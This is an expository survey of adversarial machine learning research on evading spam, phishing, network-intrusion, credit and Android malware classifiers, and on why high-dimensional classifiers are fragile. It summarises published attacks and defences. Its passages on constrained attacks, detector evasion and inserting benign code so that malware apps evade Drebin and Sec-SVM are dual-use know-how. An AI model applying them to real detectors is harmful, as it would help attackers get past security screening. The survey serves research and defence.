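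Li and Vorobeychik tested four kinds of classifier on Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. They chose the words whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail. Without an attack, the error rate stopped falling beyond some number of words. With a simulated spammer, the number of words that minimized error tended to be higher. This happened whether or not the spammer could substitute words, but substitution made evasion easier and could raise the error rate further.

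#### Merging equivalent features

Their simpler remedy is to merge equivalent features instead of dropping all but one. A single feature then records whether a message contains "money", "cash" or any listed misspelling of them, so swapping one for another doesn't change the feature's value. On the Enron emails, merging often did better than two existing methods designed for adversarial settings. It did relatively poorly on the Ling-spam collection, where an ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error rate. Merging also depends on a good list of equivalents and discards any useful differences between the merged words.

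The other remedy is to choose the weights of a linear classifier in anticipation of the attacker's response. If $F(x; w)$ is what the attacker sends instead of $x$ when the weights are $w$, the defender minimizes

$$\alpha \sum_{\text{legitimate}} h(-w\cdot x) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{malicious}} h\bigl(w\cdot F(x;w)\bigr) \;+\; \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

$h$ is the usual SVM loss, and $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of false alarms and missed attacks. The last term is the Lasso penalty, so the classifier can still drop features if doing so is worth the risk.

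This problem is too large to solve directly, so Li and Vorobeychik group the malicious samples into 100 clusters and treat the center of each as one attacker. They find the best weights against a list of known attacks, simulate the attackers' responses to those weights, add the new attacks to the list, and repeat until the list stops changing. The resulting classifier had lower error than the alternatives in every case they evaluated. It also used more features as the attacker's query budget increased, even though the penalty favors using fewer.

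The main comparisons gave the attacker only 5 or 10 queries. Lowd and Meek's spammers sent thousands of test messages, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who made that many queries.

### Removing directions instead of features

A defender can also reduce the number of dimensions without discarding any particular feature. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, proposed training the classifier on only the first $k$ of these components.

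They reasoned that a classifier needs a large weight to use a component that varies little, and that large weights help the attacker. Suppose an input scores 10, and the classifier gives a weight of 1 to a component that varies a lot and 10 to one that barely varies. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is $10/\sqrt{1^2+10^2}$, or about 1. If removing the second component lowers the score to 9, the distance rises to 9, so the classifier loses a little information but becomes much harder to evade.

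The attacker can still change every pixel of the original image, so we can directly compare the total change needed to fool the classifier before and after reducing dimension. For a linear SVM that classified digits, keeping 80 of 784 components raised the ℓ2 change needed to fool it on half the test images from 0.16 to 0.95, and lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 90.6%. Reducing dimension can therefore increase the total change an attacker needs, provided it removes directions that are more useful to the attacker than to the classifier.

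These attacks took the defence into account. An attacker who knew only the original classifier did much worse, because the transformation removed much of the attacker's change to the input. Gains were smaller on other tasks. For a neural network with two hidden layers, keeping 40 components multiplied the change an attacker needed to make by 1.5 to 2.2, depending on the attack. For a linear SVM that recognised activities from phone sensors, the factor was about 1.5, and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points.

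Bhagoji and colleagues also tried shrinking the low-variance components instead of removing them. The classifier can still use them, but it needs larger weights to do so, and larger weights are penalized more. On digits, this gave slightly better accuracy than keeping 40 components, with similar or better robustness.

#### What stronger tests found

Carlini and Wagner trained 26 copies of the same two-layer network with between 9 and 784 components and attacked each one with full knowledge of the defence. The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool. It required nearly three times as much change to the input as the network with all 784, so the defence had an effect. But almost any ordinary convolutional network, a type designed for images, was harder to fool and more accurate even without a defence.

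They then tested the same treatment on a convolutional network. They reduced each image to its first components, converted the result back into an image, and trained the network on these images. The network was no more robust than an undefended one. Bhagoji and colleagues had seen only a marginal improvement with a convolutional network, and suspected that the transformation removed local detail that such networks use.

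The idea that attacks depend on low-variance components looked stronger than it was because border pixels in the digit images are almost always black. The last components consist mostly of those pixels, so a typical attack, which changes the border slightly, stands out in them. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between attacked and clean images in CIFAR-10, and on digits they could fool the classifier while leaving the later components unchanged.

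## How correlations between features restrict an attacker

Real data barely varies in some directions because features are correlated. If two measurements nearly always rise and fall by the same amount, the difference between them hardly changes, and an attacker who alters only one of them produces a combination that rarely occurs. Whether this stops the attack depends on why the features are correlated.

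Some features are bound by rules that no real network connection breaks. A connection's total bytes equal the bytes sent plus the bytes received, and only connections that use the TCP protocol can have TCP flags, the markers that open and close them. Other features are only correlated, such as the words "lottery" and "winner" in spam. An attacker can change one without changing the other, but the result may look unusual.

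### What a hard rule does to an attack

Suppose a detector gives a weight of 3 to each kilobyte sent and 1 to each kilobyte received, and an attack scores 15. The attacker can bring the score to zero by sending 5 fewer kilobytes. Now suppose the defender adds the total as a third feature with a weight of 2, and adjusts the threshold so that the attack still scores 15. Each kilobyte the attacker cuts also lowers the total, so the score falls by 5 instead of 3, and the attacker needs to cut only 3 kilobytes.

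The attacker now has to cut fewer kilobytes, but the ℓ1 distance rises from 5 to 6 because two features each change by 3. If the total had a weight of −2 instead, each kilobyte cut would lower the score by only 1, and the attacker would have to cut 15. The same rule can therefore help or hinder an attacker, depending on the weights.

If a detector computes all three numbers from the connection itself, they will always obey the rule, because every real connection does. Rules like this are broken when someone submits a forged record, such as a loan application whose figures don't add up, or when a researcher edits feature vectors directly. Many experiments involve editing the vectors directly, so researchers need an explicit list of rules to tell which of their attacks could exist.

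*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four kinds of constraint for tabular data. Some features can't change, and others have to stay within a range. A feature's type may allow only whole numbers or a fixed set of categories. The fourth kind covers relationships between features, such as the byte total. An attack on $x$ must find a change $\delta$ that fools the classifier, stays within the budget, and leaves $x+\delta$ satisfying every constraint.

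### The cost of looking unusual

A statistical correlation doesn't rule out any change, but it makes some changes more conspicuous than others. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a change is, given how the features normally vary:

$$D(\delta) = \sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, $D$ is the ordinary ℓ2 distance.

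Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of two features, each with a variance of 1, and the features have a correlation of $\rho$. An attacker has to lower the score by 1. Lowering one feature by 1 moves the input a Mahalanobis distance of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Lowering both features by $1/2$ moves it $1/\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}$.

| Change | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one feature by 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
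| Lower both features by 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

As the correlation grows, changing one feature alone becomes more than twice as conspicuous, while changing both together becomes less conspicuous. An attacker who can change both features benefits from the correlation, because real inputs often vary in the same way.

For any linear classifier, the least conspicuous change that reaches the boundary costs

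$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}} .$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the score in the data that $\Sigma$ describes. When positively correlated features all count as evidence of malice, the score varies a lot, so a drop of a given size is less unusual. If the classifier instead uses the difference between two such features, the score varies less and the same drop is more unusual. With $\rho = 0.9$, lowering that difference by 1 requires moving a Mahalanobis distance of at least 2.24, compared with 0.71 if the features were uncorrelated.

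Bhagoji and colleagues removed directions in which the data vary little because a classifier that puts large weights on them is easy to fool with a small ℓ2 change. But changes in those directions stand out most when measured by Mahalanobis distance, so a defender who checks whether inputs look normal may want to keep them. Removing them makes sense if there is no such check.

The distance of a change is also different from the distance of the finished input, and a detector has access only to the finished input. Changing one feature alone can bring an input back into line with a correlation as well as move it out of line. Suppose the data are centred on (0, 0), the correlation is 0.9, and a malicious input starts at (1, 0), which is already an unusual combination. Lowering the first feature by 1 is a change with a distance of 2.29, but it moves the input to the centre of the data, where nothing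 looks wrong.

### Learning rules from data

Experts can write down the rules of a network protocol, but many datasets come without such rules. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the rules from examples. Their program starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. Suppose the records show remote logins (SSH) only over the TCP protocol, clock synchronisation (NTP) only over the UDP protocol, and address lookups (DNS) over both. The surviving rules then forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP.

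They applied this method to two datasets. One describes network connections by 11 features and is derived from data collected in the 1990s. The other describes 10,000 websites by 10 features, and half of the websites are phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The method found 5,330 rules for the connections and 1,995 for the websites. They then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes many features a little at each step, and up to 82% of the altered inputs broke at least one rule.

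A second program tried to repair these inputs by changing up to a fifth of their features. On the phishing data, enforcing the rules this way restored 34% of the classifier's accuracy. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that domains with such rules are naturally more robust than images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately.

Part of this gain depends on how they counted failures. They recorded any input the program couldn't repair as correctly classified, which included about 40% of PGD's phishing examples. They also built an attack that changes one feature at a time, so that it disturbs fewer relationships between features. After ten steps, at most 10% of its inputs broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the program could repair almost all of them.

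#### How good the learned rules are

A rule that no training record breaks may still be a coincidence. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training data alone, 1.7% of the unattacked test connections broke at least one. Some of the rules described habits of particular attackers, such as probing one service on many machines, and an attacker could give up those habits.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) measures how well learned rules accept real records left out of training and reject records that couldn't exist. To test rejection, the researchers altered records from a bank's marketing campaign to break one of four rules that two of them had written by hand in earlier work. They compared Sheatsley and colleagues' method with denial constraints, a kind of rule from database research that forbids certain combinations of values across a pair of records. Each denial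 constraint may have a few exceptions in the training data, so one faulty record doesn't eliminate a useful rule.

| Learned rules | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Altered records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheatsley and colleagues' method | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

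The first set misses most of the impossible records, so an attack can satisfy all 51,000 rules and still produce an impossible record. The last set catches every impossible record but also rejects most of the bank's real customer records.

Even the handwritten rules mix the two kinds of dependence. One rule requires the outcome of the previous campaign to be "unknown" if the bank had never contacted the client before, which follows from what the fields mean. Another requires every student to be single and no older than 35. That holds for 99.8% of the records, but a married student of 40 is possible. An experiment that treats this correlation as a hard rule prevents the attacker from using values that a person could truthfully put on a form.

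### Attacks that respect the rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the phishing experiment with rules learned by Sheatsley and colleagues' method and reached the opposite conclusion. In 87.6% of cases, their own attack fooled the classifier while obeying every rule. Sheatsley and colleagues had reported at most 60%. Even PGD reached 67.1% after some tuning. The same kind of rules had seemed to offer much more protection against weaker attacks.

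The new attack scales each change to the feature's normal range, since a change of 1 means something different for a yes-or-no feature than for the length of a web address. It changes numerical features by at most a thirtieth of their range. One version then undoes the least useful changes one by one, which can halve the number of features altered. Finally, a solver repairs any broken rules while changing as few features as it can. Across three datasets with 10 to 13 features each, successful attacks changed an average of 15% to 30% of the features, or roughly two to four.

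They also used the results as a guide for editing 11 real phishing pages by hand. About 55% of the edited pages evaded the classifier and kept their appearance. The attack that only kept the number of changed features low did as well as the one that also obeyed the denial constraints. The learned rules had missed some subtle dependencies, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page, so repairing an input to fit the rules could violate a real dependency. Eleven pages are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but they show that satisfying the learned rules does not guarantee a working page.

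#### More constraints, or a better attack

The experiments of Simonetto and colleagues show how much the apparent protection from constraints can depend on the attack. An earlier gradient attack, CPGD, subtracts a penalty for each broken constraint from the quantity it tries to increase. Their improved version, CAPGD, adapts its step size and repairs certain relationships between features after each step. For instance, if a feature must equal the result of a formula, CAPGD sets it to that result. A third attack, CAA, combines CAPGD with an evolutionary search, which alters many candidates and keeps the most promising.

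A later benchmark, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), tested five kinds of neural network with CAA. The table shows the percentage of inputs that one of these networks, TabNet, classified correctly in each study, with the benchmark's results in the last column.

| Task | Relationship constraints | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 14 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 11.0 |
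| Credit scoring | 9 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

Under the 360 constraints on botnet traffic (connections from hijacked computers), CAA found evasions that both gradient attacks had missed. It found a valid one for every input that TabNet had classified correctly. Three of the other four networks still classified at least 94% of the botnet traffic correctly under CAA with the same constraints, so whether valid evasions existed depended on the classifier.

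Robustness also depended on training. On credit scoring, a network called TabTransformer classified 7.9% of inputs correctly under attack after ordinary training and 70.3% after training on simulated attacks. The constraints were the same both times, so the difference came from the training.

The benchmark's malware task has just seven constraints, but all five networks classified at least 93% of its inputs correctly under attack, even with ordinary training. This may be partly because Simonetto and colleagues limit the total ℓ2 change to an input, and the malware task has 24,222 features while credit scoring has 28. If the same limit is spread evenly across all features, each malware feature can change about 1/29 as much as each credit-scoring feature. Comparing the two tasks only by their number of constraints would miss this difference.

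#### What to do with impossible attacks

Evaluators also have to decide how to count altered inputs that break a rule. Suppose an attack that ignores the rules fools a classifier with 90 of 100 inputs, but 80 of those 90 couldn't exist. If the evaluators count those 80 as successes, the success rate is 90% and the classifier looks too weak. If they count them as failures, the rate is 10% and the classifier looks strong, even though a better attack might find valid evasions for 70 of the 100 inputs.

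The second mistake is easy to overlook because discarding impossible attacks seems careful. In *TabularBench*, with ordinary training, a classifier's robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints didn't predict its robustness to attacks that obeyed them. *FraudBench* (2026) measures how conclusions about robustness change with the evaluation protocol. It covers financial records, in which amounts must be positive and the figures for a loan may have to agree arithmetically.

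Attacks that satisfy the constraints can also work on classifiers they weren't built for. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), network inputs that satisfied the constraints fooled other kinds of classifier trained on similar data up to 93% of the time for one method and up to 100% for another.

### Changes the attacker didn't choose

Editing a real object can change features that the attacker had no interest in. Suppose an attacker wants a malicious Android app to contain a map, because the detector treats maps as a sign of a legitimate app. The code for the map also contacts certain addresses, calls certain system functions and may need permission to read the phone's location. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these side-effect features. If the attacker aims for a change $\delta$,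 the finished app has the features

$$x + \delta + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ holds the side effects. They can move the score in either direction. If the map lowers the score by 3 but its permissions and function calls raise it by 4, adding it makes the app look more malicious.

Side effects prevent an attacker from setting each feature separately, but Pierazzi and colleagues worked around this by measuring the side effects in advance. They copied pieces of code from legitimate apps, inserted each into a nearly empty app, and recorded every feature that came with it. They discarded any piece that made an app look more malicious overall. For each malicious app, they chose the pieces that lowered its maliciousness score most, ignoring features the app already had. The added code never ran, so it didn't interfere with what the malware did.

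They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and attacked two detectors, Drebin and the hardened Sec-SVM, with full knowledge of both. Excluding apps on which the modification tool crashed, 100% of the modified apps evaded the detector under attack. They checked that the modified apps installed and started, but did not test every function inside them.

Sec-SVM was designed to make attackers change more features, and it did, requiring more than 50 on average. But one piece of code can supply many features at once, and modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and other general statistics from those that evaded Drebin. The number of features changed therefore greatly overstated how much harder Sec-SVM was to evade than Drebin.

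Copying whole pieces of code also preserves many correlations. A map taken from a real app comes with the function calls and addresses that normally accompany maps, so the combination looks ordinary. A single edit therefore makes the kind of coordinated change described in the Mahalanobis example. Early versions of the attack still produced some detectable combinations because they requested too many permissions. Pierazzi and colleagues then allowed each piece of code to add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

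They also prove that a real attack can exist only if some feature vector that satisfies the feature-space constraints evades the classifier. If a defender can show that no such vector exists, no side effects or clever editing can produce an attack. The guarantee for monotonic classifiers works this way, as long as attackers can only add content.

### Detectors for unusual combinations

A defender can add a second model that rejects inputs whose combination of feature values is unusual. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9, suppose this detector rejects anything more than 1 Mahalanobis unit from the centre of the data. If an attacker starts at the centre and lowers one feature by 1, the input is at a distance of 2.29 and the detector rejects it, but lowering both features by 0.5 gives a distance of only 0.51, which the detector accepts.

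At that threshold, the attacker can lower the score by up to $\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}$ without being detected. This is 1.41 when the features are uncorrelated and 1.95 when $\rho = 0.9$. An attacker who uses the correlation can therefore lower the score further than if the features were uncorrelated, although the detector stops attackers who ignore it.

Attackers can account for a detector by adding its measure of how unusual an input looks to the objective they minimize. The added term works like the density term in mimicry attacks, but is specific to one detector.

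Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, proposed in seven papers over about a year. Many failed to detect attacks by someone who didn't know a detector was in use. All ten failed when Carlini and Wagner tailored the attack's objective to each detector, including in tests where the attacker couldn't see inside the model. The designers had found real differences between attacked and ordinary images, but these were specific to the attacks they had tried, and other attacks could avoid producing them.

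Those results date from 2017 and concern images, where no hard rule links one pixel to another, but the experiments with tabular data had similar results. A check based on Sheatsley and colleagues' learned rules would have caught up to 82% of PGD's inputs, but almost none from their one-feature-at-a-time attack after repair. If 1.7% of legitimate connections break a learned rule, the check would also raise 17,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million legitimate connections a day.

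Ben-Tov and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the repair step may leave its own traces, because a solver tends to change more features by smaller amounts than real variation does. A statistical test might detect this, but they haven't tried it, and an attacker could add that test to the attack's objective. They also suggested giving the classifier extra features computed from the existing ones by formulas too complicated for an attacker to learn from data. In credit scoring, lenders often derive such features internally, where applicants can't see them. This makes the score harder for an attacker to predict, but an attacker who submits a real application doesn't need to know the formula to satisfy it, because the lender's system computes the value.

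## How small changes to many features add up

An attacker who can change every feature slightly doesn't need to change any single feature a lot. This is why the change needed in the example with 100 equally weighted features, measured in ℓ∞, stayed at 1 however many features the defender added. Images are well suited to this kind of attack because nobody notices if every pixel becomes a shade lighter or darker. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why such small changes fool classifiers with many inputs, and the explanations differ on whether the number of features is the cause.

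### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear score $w \cdot x$. As the ℓ∞ formula for linear classifiers implies, an attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$ does best to move every feature by that amount against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

$$\epsilon|w_1| + \dots + \epsilon|w_d| = \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

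If the average absolute weight across $d$ features is $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m d$. Doubling the number of features doubles this shift if the new weights are as large as the old ones, even though no feature changes by more than $\epsilon$.

Random changes of the same size do much less, because most of them cancel. With 10,000 weights of magnitude $m$, random changes of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ typically move the score by about $100\,\epsilon m$, but an attacker who chooses the signs moves it by $10{,}000\,\epsilon m$. A classifier can therefore be accurate on images with camera noise and still fail under attack.

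Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. For neural networks, they replaced the sign of the weights with the sign of the gradient, a one-step attack known as the fast gradient sign method. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits before adversarial training, which means training on simulated attacks, and 17.9% afterward. Training on randomly altered digits instead left the error rate at 86% or more. These early results measure resistance to a single-step attack that later attacks have surpassed.

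The argument carries over to a neural network only if the network's output is roughly linear near the input. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Such a network is made of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its fast gradient sign version crosses many pieces, more than a line in a random direction does, and concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation. The result does contradict the assumption that an attack stays within one piece. But the slopes of neighbouring pieces may differ a lot or hardly at all, so the number of pieces crossed doesn't show how inaccurate the linear approximation is.

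### Why the growth is closer to a square root

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested the approximation more directly. They trained networks in several ways and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. Vulnerability closely followed the size of the gradient for every training method. For changes that small, the linear part of the network's response seems to account for most of the damage.

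They also corrected the predicted rate of growth. The linear argument holds $m$ fixed as $d$ grows, but designers normally start training with random weights whose typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a unit with $d$ inputs, so that signals neither explode nor fade as they pass through the layers. Substituting $m = 1/\sqrt{d}$ gives

$$\epsilon m d = \epsilon\sqrt{d} .$$

An image with four times as many pixels is then twice as vulnerable to a change of the same size per pixel.

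Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for deep networks before training. An ℓp attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ by about $\epsilon\lVert\partial_x\mathcal{L}\rVert_q$, where $\partial_x\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. In an untrained network,

$$\lVert\partial_x\mathcal{L}\rVert_q \propto d^{\frac1q-\frac12} .$$

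They then let the attacker's budget grow as $d^{1/p}$, which keeps the change per pixel constant, and obtained $\sqrt{d}$ for every kind of attack. The formula gives quite different results if the total budget stays fixed.

| Cost that limits the attacker | Damage with a fixed total budget | Damage with a fixed budget per feature |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$ | Grows as $\sqrt{d}$ |
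| ℓ2 | Doesn't depend on $d$ | Grows as $\sqrt{d}$ |
| ℓ∞ | Grows as $\sqrt{d}$ | Grows as $\sqrt{d}$ |

The claim that these networks become more vulnerable as inputs get larger therefore applies to the change per feature, or to ℓ∞ change, for which the per-feature and total budgets are the same. Change per feature is a reasonable measure for comparing images of different resolutions. But measured by total ℓ2 change, an untrained network with a million inputs is no easier to fool than one with a thousand.

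The proof assumes a network of ReLU layers in which about half the units are switched off, regardless of the weights. Each unit's weights must have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs, and they must be uncorrelated with one another and independent of the weights in other layers. The network's inputs must also connect to the output in equivalent ways. These assumptions hold, or nearly hold, when training starts, but training changes the weights. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, a common design in which a layer's input is added to its output.

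#### Enlarged images

To test whether this growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32-by-32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. They trained networks of the same size and similar structure on each version. Accuracy was the same at every resolution, but the gradient's ℓ1 norm still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with it.

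The largest version contains 64 copies of every original pixel, so its extra features are perfectly redundant. A linear classifier could give each copy 1/64 of the original pixel's weight. This leaves $\lVert w\rVert_1$ unchanged, so the classifier would be as hard to fool as before under an ℓ∞ limit. A classifier for the enlarged images therefore doesn't have to be more vulnerable, but ordinary training doesn't find the weights that average the copies.

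As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues adversarially trained networks against stronger attacks, vulnerability grew more slowly with input dimension and eventually stopped growing. Accuracy held up at first and began to fall at about the point where vulnerability had nearly stopped depending on dimension. At any given level of accuracy, networks trained this way were about as vulnerable on enlarged images as on the originals.

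Shrinking the images first would also remove the copies, but it does worse when the extra pixels contain real detail. On about 80,000 photographs that were originally 256 pixels a side, adversarial training at full resolution gave a much better combination of accuracy and robustness than the same training on reduced versions. But the protection was weaker on test images, where gradients stayed much larger than on training images, and this gap widened with dimension.

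### One strong feature and many weak ones

Copied pixels add no information, but when each extra feature adds a little, a classifier that ignores those features loses accuracy. *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) models this case.

Each input in the model has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.7 and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

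With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 features reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, which puts the mean three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.87% of the time.

If the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class, each feature's mean moves from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average is right only 0.13% of the time. Each change is small compared with the feature's noise. The total ℓ2 change is $0.06 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 6$, while two ordinary inputs of the same class are typically about 141 apart.

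The effect of the number of features again depends on how the change is measured. In the table, $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ keeps the accuracy of the average at 99.87%, so the features get weaker as their number grows. Each row describes changes that reduce this accuracy to 0.13%. The last column is for an attacker who changes as few features as possible but can't move any of them by more than 3.

| Weak features | Change to each (ℓ∞) | Total ℓ2 change | Total ℓ1 change | Fewest features changed |
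|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 6 | 60 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 6 | 600 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 6 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

Extra features help an attacker limited by ℓ∞, hurt one limited by ℓ1 or by the number of features they can change, and make no difference to one limited by ℓ2. They help under ℓ∞ only because the features also get weaker. If the new features were as informative as the old ones, $\eta$ would stay the same, and the attacker would need the same change per feature and a larger total change. A spammer can't change the presence of a word by 0.06, so the last two columns are the ones that matter for word features.

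#### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. If a classifier is right on at least $1-\delta$ of unattacked inputs, then against an attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$ or more it is right on at most

$$\tfrac{7}{3}\,\delta .$$

A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs therefore has at most 2.3% under attack, and one with 90% has at most 23%.

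The 7/3 comes from an attack that leaves the strong feature alone and shifts the weak ones by $2\eta$ toward the other class. An attacked input whose strong feature is right then looks the same as an unattacked input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it can get only one of them right. Inputs of the first kind make up 70% of the data and those of the second kind 30%, so for each unattacked input of the second kind that the classifier gets wrong, it can get 7/3 as many attacked inputs of the first kind right.

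The bound is tight at $\delta = 0.3$, where a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 70% of the time with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that when $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, ordinary training of a linear SVM produces the accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces the 70% one. More data doesn't remove the trade-off, because it is a property of the distribution.

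A similar pattern appeared in linear classifiers that told handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to many pixels that were barely correlated with the digit, including some in the background. Adversarial training used only a few strongly correlated pixels. Ordinary training on just those pixels did about as well as adversarial training, consistent with the finding that feature selection helps against attackers who change every feature a little.

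#### When the weak features share their noise

The 99.87% depends on independent noise. If every pair of weak features has a correlation of $\rho$, given the label, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{1+(d-1)\rho}{d} .$$

With $\rho = 0.01$ and 10,000 features, the variance of the average is about 0.0101 instead of 0.0001. The standard deviation rises from 0.01 to 0.1, so the mean is only 0.3 standard deviations from zero. The average then has the correct sign about 62% of the time, roughly as often as if there were only 100 features and they were independent. Adding more features barely helps, because the variance can't fall below $\rho$.

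In this case a designer who wants robustness gives up very little accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 70% of the time, and the best combination of all the features is right about 71%. Weak features force a trade-off only if their noise is nearly independent or a classifier can cancel the shared part. A classifier can't cancel it here because the weak features all shift the same way with the label and share the same noise, so no combination of them beats their average. With other patterns of correlation, subtracting one feature from another might remove the noise and keep the signal.

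### Patterns that people don't notice

The model leaves open whether photographs contain useful weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do, and called a feature non-robust if it helps predict the label in ordinary data but can be reversed by a small change to the input.

The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong. The researchers changed each training image slightly so that an existing network took it for some other class, then labelled it as that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to any person. They trained a new network on only these images, and it did far better than guessing on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The small changes connected the dogs to the label "cat", so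 some of those changes must have resembled patterns in photographs of real cats.

In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust classifier. This resembles training on only the strongly correlated pixels, except that the features are patterns that a network found.

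Two replies from the same year limit what the first experiment proves. In *Adversarial Examples are Just "Bugs", Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled one network but not others. When he repeated the experiment with these changes, the new network learned nothing useful about real photographs. So some adversarial examples exploit faults of a single network rather than patterns in the data. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes on unaltered images. The mistaken labels carry information about how the other network classifies, so learning from them doesn't require adversarial changes.

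Neither reply rules out non-robust features. Together they suggest that an adversarial example can have more than one cause, and that success in the mislabelling experiment is easier than it first appears.

### When training averages what it could keep apart

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier has to be less accurate. With the enlarged images, a classifier could be robust without losing accuracy, but ordinary training did not find such a solution. Several theoretical papers study why ordinary training fails in this way on data that form clusters.

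Suppose the inputs form $k$ tight clusters, half of them malicious and half legitimate. Their centres all have length $R$ and lie at right angles to each other. One way to classify them is to add up the malicious centres, subtract the legitimate ones, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. A malicious centre then has a score of $R^2$, and the weight vector has length $R\sqrt{k}$, so the ℓ2 distance from the centre to the boundary is

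$$\frac{R^2}{R\sqrt{k}} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

A classifier that recognises each cluster separately can put its boundary halfway between any two centres, at a distance of $R/\sqrt{2}$ from each. With 100 clusters, the averaging classifier fails after a change of $0.1R$, while the separate-cluster classifier withstands changes up to about $0.71R$, although both classify unattacked inputs perfectly. The attack on the averaging classifier moves the input slightly away from every malicious centre and slightly towards every legitimate one. The total ℓ2 change is small, so the weakness doesn't result from measuring change per feature.

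*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved that training can lead to this kind of fragility. It studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on clustered data, with cluster centres nearly at right angles to each other. Gradient training produced networks that classified new data well but could be fooled by small changes to the input, even though a much more robust network of the same type existed. Both fit the training data, so training loss alone does not favour the robust one.

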